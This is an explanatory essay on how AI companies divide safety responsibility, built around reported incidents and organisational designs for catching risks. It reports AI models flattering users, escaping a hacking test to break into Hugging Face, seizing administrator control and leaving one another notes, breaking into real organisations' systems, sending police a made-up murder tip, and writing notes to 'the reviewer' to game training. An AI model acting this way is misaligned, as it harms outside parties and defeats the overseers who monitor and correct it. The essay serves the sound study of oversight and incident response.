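OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. Automated tests measured the model's personality and its skills, such as math and coding. Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it felt, which staff called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch but dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, a small number of ordinary users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions of a product.

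Many people at OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk. The company's guidelines for model behavior discouraged it, staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the launch review included none of that research, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Nobody was responsible for showing before release that the model wasn't sycophantic.

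Some of the designers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between their unease and good test results, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it.

The warning therefore reached the decision-makers, who didn't act on it. It was also weak, because nobody had looked specifically for sycophancy. With a test for it, the designers could have brought a bad score to the meeting rather than a feeling that something was wrong.

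The A/B test was a poor check on this model because it partly measured whether users were pleased, which the model had been partly trained to achieve. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also look at those ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

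A separate safety team with the same remit wouldn't have helped much, since its tests covered deliberate misuse of the model. The designers were closer to the problem, but their judgment counted for less than the metrics. OpenAI later promised to treat behavior such as deception or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch review. These changes widen the remit and give testers' judgment more weight, although the company didn't say that a tester could block a launch alone.

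### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while looking for the test answers.

According to the technical report, people at OpenAI had several chances to recognize the danger:

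- Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
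- On July 5, after an internal service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.
- On July 8, agents got onto the internet again.
- On July 19, another alert led to the investigation in which OpenAI worked out, a day later, that its own models had probably attacked Hugging Face.

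By then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system without naming OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible.

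All three kinds of failure occurred here. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The on-call staff noticed a problem on June 27 but let the test continue. Information also didn't reach the leaders in charge of incident response. When they dealt with the damaged service on July 5 and 6, they didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had found a message board eight days earlier and another team had seen the activity in May.

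This case is the best evidence of the group that the division of responsibility mattered. One team knew agents were communicating and reaching the internet, and another knew agents had taken over an internal service. Someone who knew both facts would have had a much stronger reason to keep the tests closed on July 7. OpenAI says such behavior doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take experts in alignment, safety, security and model training.

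The category problem may also explain the June 27 decision. A model that starts scanning a network looks less alarming during a hacking test. If the responders asked only whether they were dealing with an intruder, the answer was no. The oil facility's staff made a similar mistake after losing a pump, when they asked whether the loss counted as a "change". This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasoning.

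Incident responders knew about the message board in June, but their own leaders did not know about it in July. Some of the information therefore stalled within incident response, so the boundary between departments was not solely to blame.

OpenAI's rules also focused on releases. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required safeguards before it deployed a model with "high" capability, and required them during development as well only if the model reached "critical". The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a committee that reviews releases might never have had a reason to discuss it.

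The company has since expanded the automated monitoring that reads its models' reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test. A team had already noticed the behavior more than six weeks before the breach, and a security tool had raised an alert two weeks before it.

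OpenAI's other changes address that problem more directly. It is centralizing its incident response and writing rules for which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test. If the new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity had applied on June 27, and the alert had counted as serious enough, the responders would have had to pause unless they had a reason to continue.

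Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI says more cautiously that some of the signals could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would need to know how many other alerts they handled that week and how many of those were false alarms.

Outside reviewers haven't settled whether the division of responsibility mattered. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models behaved. They took no payment. Their review concentrated on July 7 to July 13 and excluded the earlier incidents in training and how OpenAI investigated. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI. The explanation of why the warnings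 in May and June led nowhere therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's review. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that staff were briefing the committee regularly, but it did not indicate whether the committee had heard about the message board before the attack.

### A test that two companies shared

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, and it found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company that was a partner in the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet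 access.

Responsibility in this case was dispersed across two companies rather than within one. Anthropic owned the models and its partner ran the environment, so each could easily have assumed that the other had checked the connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the setup of the environment.

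Anthropic had been building a monitoring system for its own coding agents since the spring. It writes that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it used automated tools to review a sample of transcripts afterward.

Sampling is a weak way to find rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that four incidents each leave one transcript and reviewers check a random 10% of all transcripts. The chance that they see at least one of the four is about 34%. If they check 1%, it is about 4%. A company can therefore have a review process and still be unlikely to find a serious problem.

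Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that even the special search in July missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so evidence of a break-in had been in the company's records for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

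The failure was that nobody looked, and a bigger central safety team might not have looked either, since the existing monitoring staff had focused on internal coding agents. The company discovered the gap in its first internal search only when it prepared files for METR, an outside organization, although METR didn't find the incident.

Anthropic's remedy leaves much of the work to its partners but specifies what they have to do. The company has asked them to verify before every test that the environment is closed, tell the model clearly what is off-limits, and use a monitor that stops the test and alerts a person if the model goes out of bounds. Anthropic follows the same practices internally. This makes it harder for either side to assume that the other has checked.

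### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a police tip form, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

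The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Whoever wrote them had a reasonable list of dangers, but it didn't include submitting forms.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them.

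Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and the company spent the rest completing a technical review. The police called the whole delay "unacceptable", but its two parts need different remedies. The first needs better monitoring, and the second needs a rule about when to tell outsiders about something the company is still investigating.

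The huge search Anthropic described on September 9 was for break-ins. Even if it covered this run, a polite message in a public web form could easily have seemed harmless.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models exploited software flaws on real servers or worked around restrictions to get data that was supposed to cost money. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the tip, since nobody investigated it. But nobody investigated because a spam filter caught it, and the model could have sent the same tip to a police department that reads every message it receives.

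Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also moving its internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure. Like OpenAI, it responded to a scattered problem by centralizing control.

### Dangers that companies caught

A fair comparison must include cases where the system worked, and the clearest is OpenAI's discovery in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. When OpenAI announced this, it was also pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The pause is well confirmed. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that many Astra projects were still on hold and that safety and alignment work would move first to the new, more secure systems.

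Cyberattacks were a tracked category, with tests and a threshold agreed in advance. Sycophancy had neither in April 2025.

The timing makes Astra weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI found the problem less than three weeks after it discovered the Hugging Face breach, when everyone at the company must have been thinking about hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new measures as more than a reaction to the breach. A better example may be June 2025, a year before the breach, when OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and expanded its testing as its models approached the "high" threshold for biology.

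Anthropic's best catch began with a detail about as small as the edited log. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its training. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this.

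By spring, however, Anthropic was producing training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practices) faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. A central group rebuilt the review process, each environment's builders tested and fixed it, and every repaired environment had to be certified again before use. The company flagged problems in over 10% of the environments.

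Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

To learn what effect the flawed environments could have, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's regular models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment is good evidence that the reviewers were removing something dangerous. It can't show how much of the danger other people would have caught without the reviewers, and Anthropic chose which successes to publish.

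### How long the companies took

The delays differ enormously:

| Event | First sign | Company recognized the problem | Delay | Main stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease before the release of April 24–25, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | Days | Decision-makers didn't act on a vague warning |
| Hugging Face breach | About May 26, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 8 weeks | Warnings didn't reach the right leaders, and staff let a test continue |
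| Break-in during an outside test of a Claude model | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | Nobody saw it |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 | 10 weeks | Nobody saw it |
| Astra's hacking ability | Early August 2026 | August 6, 2026 | Days | None |

The response to a danger before release was quickest where a specialist team had a test, a threshold and a plan, and slowest in tests that nobody was fully monitoring. The GPT-4o problem was also discovered within days, but only after the model's public release.

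The comparison makes the tracked category look better than it should, though. The first known sign of Astra's hacking ability was the test result itself, so there was no earlier hint to overlook. Astra may have been able to hack that well for some time before anyone tested it. The police tip, by contrast, has an exact time stamp.

The comparison also covers two companies that have large safety functions and publish long accounts of their mistakes. Other companies disclose less. Bot Mutiny relays a report by The Verge that Google's Gemini model guessed login details to get into the websites of three real companies during a test in May 2026, and that Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

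A company with hardly any safety staff might have just as many incidents and find almost none of them. Counting disclosed incidents would then make the least careful company look the safest. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which studies AI systems, called Anthropic's October disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

### Haste, difficulty and culture

Perhaps the companies were in a hurry, and the division of responsibility was only a small part of the problem. Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up with new training environments. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. If it had waited another week, someone might have asked how the agents had learned to do that.

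Haste explains the restart better than it explains why the leaders of incident response weren't told about the message board. People at OpenAI had about six weeks to tell them, from late May to early July. That is plenty of time to write a memo, even at a busy company, if someone knows it is their job and who should receive it.

Technical difficulty is a more serious rival explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident when Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a hacking test. The institute has no product to launch and employs specialists for this kind of work. It had given the model internet access on purpose, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the model to avoid the internet. If independent specialists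 can misjudge a model this badly, a better division of responsibility at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't have prevented every incident.

OpenAI's models also escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about, so it would be unfair to expect the company to have fixed it. The difficulty of finding the flaw explains the escape, but it doesn't explain why responders let the test continue on June 27 when they knew that agents were misusing an internal service. The connection in the tests that Anthropic shared with its partner was an ordinary mistake that one check beforehand would probably have caught.

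David Robinson blames OpenAI's culture. He worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

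AI companies tend to assume that they can fix problems as they appear. Robinson's main argument is that this trial-and-error approach is bound to fail once AI agents act on their own. He regards the Hugging Face attack as typical of the industry rather than a freak accident. He thinks AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also wants a new science of controlling autonomous agents, because he doesn't think new rules and laws will be enough.

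A simple calculation supports him. Fixing a problem after it appears prevents that failure from recurring, but it doesn't prevent new kinds of failure. Suppose each launch has a 5% chance of producing a new kind of serious failure. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one is about 46%, even if the company learns perfectly from every mistake. The 5% is invented, but with any fixed chance per launch, such a failure becomes almost certain after enough launches, and a company that launches more often reaches that point sooner.

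Whether trial and error is an acceptable way to discover risks depends on how bad the first failure of each kind can be. It is reasonable for failures like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days after learning something its tests hadn't shown. But Robinson asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals' computers, and a company couldn't undo that harm by restoring an earlier model.

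OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't really answer Robinson, since he is criticizing the method of strengthening practices after each incident. Astra is a better answer, because OpenAI paused work in response to a test result, before the model had done any known harm. But the company had been preparing for that danger since 2023, and Robinson is most worried about dangers nobody has prepared for.

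The nuclear comparison also offers limited reassurance. TEPCO had backup systems at its nuclear plants and a central risk committee, but the committee's list of risks left out the worst one. Reactor engineers at least know a good deal about how reactors fail, whereas OpenAI's staff were surprised to find agents leaving each other messages.

Culture and structure are hard to separate in practice. The on-call staff may have let the test run on June 27 because they expected trouble for interrupting expensive research, which would be a cultural problem. Or they may have done so because nobody had told them what another team saw in May. That would be a structural problem, and a more cautious person in the same position might have made the same decision. OpenAI says it is still examining the practices that shaped its response.

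## How can central and distributed responsibility be combined and checked?

The staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on June 27 were close to the problem. A central team could have connected it with what another team had seen in May, but would have been further from the test. Several companies and researchers have tried to design structures that combine closeness to the work with a view across teams. Such a structure has to ensure that somebody notices the risk, that the news reaches someone in charge, and that this person has the power and a reason to act.

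### Specialists in the units who answer to the center

At the oil company that Monteiro and colleagues studied, safety managers worked at the production sites, and the site bosses judged their performance. In a companion paper, Monteiro and colleagues propose keeping safety experts at the sites but having them report to senior specialists in a separate chain that runs to the top of the company.

An expert who works at the site is more likely to hear that someone has switched off a gas detector. A solid reporting line to the center makes it easier for the expert to pass this on, because the plant manager no longer decides the expert's pay. If the plant manager refuses to act, the expert's senior boss can take the matter higher.

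At an AI company, a safety researcher could work with the team building the coding model and read the model's transcripts, but report to the head of safety, who would set her goals. If the product lead called an edited log harmless, she could disagree without risking her bonus. Even with this reporting line, she would eat lunch with the product team every day and might gradually come to share its view of what is normal.

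The design is a proposal, so it has no measured results. The incidents at the oil company show what went wrong under a different structure, which is weaker evidence for the design than if a company had adopted it and become safer.

BP set up a similar arrangement after its 2010 blowout. EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* (2010) describes a central function with experts in the operating units, including refineries and exploration projects. The function would hold all operations to common standards, audit them, and have authority to intervene in any of BP's technical activities. Its head, Mark Bly, reported directly to the chief executive.

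Giving safety experts the power to intervene helps when managers receive warnings but don't act on them. The oil company's expert could only recommend a halt to hot bolting and hope that senior leaders agreed. BP also planned to review how it rewarded performance, which HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, considered the most interesting part of the plan. At the Texas City refinery, cost had counted for half of the bonus formula. If a company keeps such a formula, its safety experts will have to keep overruling managers who are acting on the incentives it gives them.

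The department was fully operational by June 2011, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). Bly told staff he was confident that BP would become safer. However, these early accounts describe the department's powers and staffing but contain no measurements of its effect.

The effect of restructuring would be difficult to measure. Monteiro and colleagues observe that companies change their structures only after a major accident. Such an accident also brings more inspections and more money for repairs, and it makes managers more nervous, so the company's safety record would probably improve for a few years even if the new department did nothing.

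### The three lines model

The most widely used combination is the "three lines" model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how an AI company could adopt it:

- The people who build the product own its risks. At an AI company these are the research leads and product managers, and above them an executive such as the chief technology officer.
- Risk and compliance staff supply expertise the builders lack, and challenge them when they accept too much risk.
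- Internal auditors, who are independent of management, check the work of both groups and report to the board.

The builders are supposed to spot problems early, and the risk staff are supposed to recognize what the builders misjudge. The auditors look for risks that have no owner, or that two teams each believe the other is handling. They also give the board its own source of information, which it needs because most directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them.

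Schuett advises against giving the risk staff's job to a company's existing technical safety, ethics or governance teams, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. He wrote this before the leading companies published their safety frameworks, and a team that now advises on whether a model is safe to release already does much of that job. But his advice still raises a concern about safety researchers who move into product teams, because if the same person designs a safeguard and judges whether it works, nobody challenges her work until an audit.

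In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. However, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence about internal audit alone. In a study based on a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. But the study measured perceptions, and managers who have just been audited may want to believe the audit helped.

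One criticism Schuett reviews is that risk staff may not realize they see only what the builders choose to show them. Suppose the builders, risk staff and auditors would each catch 70% of serious problems if they looked for themselves. If all three look independently, together they miss 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the risk staff and auditors only read the builders' reports, the company can still miss 30%.

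Wells Fargo had versions of all three groups, but its central risk officer relied on what the Community Bank's own risk officer reported.

### What internal auditors could check

Stelling and colleagues found that most leading AI companies haven't committed to involving internal auditors. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers should have this function, but warns that auditors add friction, that senior management can capture them, and that their value depends on how well they spot practices that don't work.

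In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) use their own judgments, rather than measurements, to compare three things auditors could examine.

| What the auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behavior and abilities | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it, such as logging, access and monitoring | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
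| Governance: who decides, and how concerns reach them | Slowly | Low | Low |

Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine about one in three. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about governance to last because decision rights seldom change. That may be optimistic for OpenAI, which closed three specialist teams in less than two years.

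The cheaper audits might be the ones that help our engineer. In a systems audit, auditors would check whether the logs record what the model did and whether anyone reads them. In a governance audit, they could take ten old concerns and trace each one from the person who raised it to the person who closed it. Most of this requires ordinary audit skills rather than machine learning expertise.

Auditors work better when they can see technical material, but every extra person with access is a security risk. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and controls how much each one sees. The White House accord also combines internal and outside checking. Stan reports that its six signatories have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

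### Risks that arise between teams

Making each unit responsible for its own risks leaves out dangers that arise when one team hands something to another. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) gives the example of Robodebt, an automated system the Australian government used to pursue people for welfare debts. The system averaged each person's income and treated the result as the exact amount earned in every two-week period, although an average doesn't show what someone was paid in a particular period. It raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts.

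A coding model that edits its logs could cause a similar problem. The team that built the model may know that its logs are unreliable, while a separate monitoring team treats them as a record of what happened. Iyer recommends naming an owner for each handover between teams, as well as for each part.

Iyer scored hypothetical teams rather than observing real ones. The main finding, that the worst and least covered failures occur at these boundaries, depends on the assumption that AI teams currently have no such owners. Still, naming an owner takes very little effort, and OpenAI's trouble connecting the warnings of May, June and July suggests that the gap is real.

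### Novo Nordisk's traveling reviewers

*Knowledge Gaps, Brokering and Learned Ignorance* (Rerup, 2002) describes how specialists at Novo Nordisk, a Danish insulin maker, saw a danger years before it became a crisis. Around 1990 and 1991, they realized that the company's factories would not satisfy changing American rules on how drug makers document their production. They concluded in internal reports that some factories could not be upgraded to comply. Requests for investment sat with managers, "simply collecting dust", as the executive Henrik Gürtler put it.

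Middle managers were filtering the news, some because they thought they already knew what top management needed to hear. Novo had also merged in 1989, and top management had made clear that it wanted no open conflict. Rerup's later article, *Attentional Triangulation* (2009), describes how people at different levels of the hierarchy paid attention to different issues.

In 1994 inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration found more than 100 violations. Novo discarded six months of production, losing around $50 million, and had to ask its largest competitor, Eli Lilly, to help supply its customers.

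Gürtler then led the design of a new system. Novo chose 14 respected managers from more than 120 applicants to become "facilitators", usually for three to five years. They visit units in pairs, spend about 120 days a year on location, and interview roughly 40% of the people in each unit. They ask people to describe their daily work and to say whether anything is going on that they don't approve of. Each visit ends with a report that includes at least one improvement and a deadline, and the facilitators return to check that the unit has made it. The reports go to the chief executive of Novo's holding company, who discusses them with top management every month.

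The interviews give a specialist a way around her own manager, and the reports bypass the layer that had blocked the earlier warnings. The deadline and the return visit exist because the company once received good reports and ignored them. The facilitators tell the local manager whom to contact instead of fixing problems themselves, so the unit remains responsible for them. That may also limit organizational licensing, since a unit can't hand its problems over to the facilitators.

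Traveling reviewers are slow, however. Novo's two operating companies had about 19,700 employees, so interviewing 40% of them means nearly 7,900 conversations. If each pair of facilitators holds eight a day, 14 facilitators need about 14 months to finish. An AI company that released a major model every 110 days would release almost four in that time. The facilitators might be good at discovering that engineers are afraid to report odd logs, but they would probably arrive too late to help with any particular log.

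Facilitators can also be wrong. One local manager complained that they had talked only to people who misunderstood him. The facilitators replied that if his employees misunderstood him, he had to solve that problem. They may have been right, but if reviewers can treat any objection as further evidence for their findings, someone else needs to review their work.

The 14 facilitators cost $4.2 million a year, about 0.2% of the group's costs. Preventing one loss of $50 million would pay for nearly 12 years of their work, and Gürtler calls them a very good investment. Rerup's 2002 paper doesn't test whether the facilitators prevented anything. He interviewed leading people who had developed or maintained the system, including Gürtler, and they approved their own interviews. Although the paper is good evidence of how the system worked, it is weak evidence that the system made the company safer.

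### What experts prefer

MIT Sloan Management Review's panel preferred central accountability with distributed responsibility, but this is expert opinion, and the panel measured no results. One member, from Intel, described a central council that reviews AI projects throughout their development, and recommended supporting such a team with a network of champions in the business units. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralized management, arguing that sending every project through the same checks works badly for complex projects.

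The article also recommends that front-line managers report back on which rules are working. A central team that only sends out standards is unlikely to learn when a standard misses something.

There is little or no evidence that any of these designs reduces serious accidents, so a company that adopts one has to find out for itself what it is still missing.

### Estimating the risks that nobody listed

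Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture–recapture, also works to some extent for lists of risks.

Suppose the central safety team lists 30 risks from a new model. The product units list 24 without seeing the central team's list, and 12 risks appear on both. The central team has therefore found 12 of the units' 24, or half. If it is just as good at finding the risks that the units missed, its 30 risks are half of the total:

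30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two lists contain 42 different risks (30 + 24 − 12), so about 18 are on neither. The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

| Risks on both lists | Estimated total | Known | Probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | 46 | 44 |
| 12 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| 16 | 45 | 38 | 7 |
| 20 | 36 | 34 | 2 |

With lists this short, the estimate is rough even if every assumption holds. A standard approximate 95% range for the total is about 42 to 75, so between zero and 33 could be missing.

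The more serious problem is that two groups can agree because they share a blind spot. If everybody at the company learned about AI risk from the same framework, and 40 real risks lie outside it, both groups will draw their lists from the 60 inside. The calculation still gives 60, but the true total is 100, so the company has missed 58 risks rather than 18. A milder version of this happens almost everywhere, because some risks are so conspicuous that both groups list them, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If shared assumptions are the main source of error, the figure of 18 missed risks is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

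The formula can instead overestimate the total if the groups divide the work. If the central team looks only for weapons and cyberattacks and the units look only for everyday failures, they might have just three risks in common. The formula would then give a total of 240, even if the groups had missed very little. Combined designs encourage this specialization, so for this exercise the company has to ask both groups the same broad question.

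Someone also has to decide which entries match. If one list has "edits its logs" and the other has "hides failures from users", treating them as the same risk raises the overlap to 13 and lowers the estimate of missing risks from 18 to about 14. The method also counts risks without measuring their severity, so the 18 could all be trivial, or one could lead to another incident like Hugging Face.

Software engineers have used capture–recapture for decades to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Laboratories described the approach in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992). Lionel Briand and colleagues checked such estimates against data from actual inspections in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). They found that with too few inspectors, no version of the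 method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

The method needs at least two lists, so a company should keep each unit's list separate instead of merging them. Briand and colleagues recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form uses the number of risks that only one reviewer found, because if there are many of these, the reviewers probably all missed some others. Suppose five reviewers list 42 different risks, and 15 of those appear on only one list. The estimated total is 42 + 15 × 4/5 = 54, so an estimated 12 risks are missing from every list.

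A list of risks written by someone outside the company can reveal assumptions that the insiders share. If the insiders' lists agree closely but the outsider names ten serious risks that none of them included, the company learns more from those ten risks than from the formula.

### Who noticed first

A discovery log covers things that have gone wrong, whereas capture–recapture covers risks people can imagine. For each incident, the company records who noticed it first, when they noticed it, when the news reached someone who could act, and when that person acted.

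Novo's specialists noticed their problem around 1990 or 1991, but top management did not discover the crisis until 1993 or 1994. Most of the delay was therefore in the middle of the hierarchy, and hiring more specialists would not have shortened it.

After a few years, the company can also use the log to check whether a central team has made everyone else less watchful. Suppose product staff were the first to notice 12 of 20 incidents in the year before the company set up a safety team, and 4 of 20 two years later. The drop might mean that the safety team notices incidents sooner, or it might be organizational licensing. If the staff's share also fell for incidents outside the safety team's remit, and outsiders were noticing those first instead, licensing would be the better explanation. The bank studies had no data of this kind.

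The log contains only what somebody eventually noticed. Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 would not have appeared in it until August. People may also misreport dates if managers use the log to assign blame, because anyone who wrote "I saw it in May" would be admitting fault.

### Concerns that fit no category

Concerns that match none of the company's categories, such as the engineer's edited log, belong in a second record. A named person needs to read every entry and reply by a set date. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its models' behavior didn't always fit the usual types of incident. Staff could report such behavior in a record like this.

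Suppose three engineers on different teams each see a model edit a log in the same month. One files a bug report, another opens a security ticket, and the third mentions it in a chat. On its own, each case looks like a curiosity. If all three reports are collected in one place, somebody might decide to build a test for the behavior.

The company should also keep the concerns it dismisses. If a dismissed concern about an edited log later turns out to have mattered, investigators can look at everything else people reported that month and judge more fairly whether anyone should have picked it out. They can calculate how often dismissed concerns become real incidents. If one in 500 does, dismissing most of them quickly is sensible, provided that incident isn't catastrophic.

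An empty record may mean that the categories are excellent, that people are forcing their concerns into the nearest category, or that they have stopped reporting.

### Cost, confusion and weak lines

Several layers of oversight take money and time. Critics of the three lines model call it bureaucratic, and auditing an AI model requires scarce specialists. A startup with 30 employees would probably do better to give one trusted person the right to delay a release and direct access to the board. The case for several layers is stronger at a large company, where no single person can follow everything.

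More layers can also make it unclear who must answer for a decision. Schuett quotes a common complaint about the three lines: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He advises against splitting final responsibility for AI risk between executives, because splitting it dilutes it. A company can let any number of people look for problems and raise concerns, and still name one person to answer for each decision. It also needs a rule for what happens when that person and the safety specialist disagree. Anthropic's 2025 policy did not clearly provide one.

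The last objection is that a combined design may exist only on the organization chart, because a dotted reporting line often has little influence. Some management theorists suggest strengthening it by appointing specialists whom everyone respects. Monteiro and colleagues accept that this helps but note that it gives the specialists no formal authority.

An auditor could find out whether a safety specialist's reporting line gives her any authority by asking who wrote her last performance review, who could dismiss her, when she last stopped something, and what happened to her career afterward. If nobody can remember her stopping anything, the auditor should look at a few decisions she disagreed with and see who got their way.
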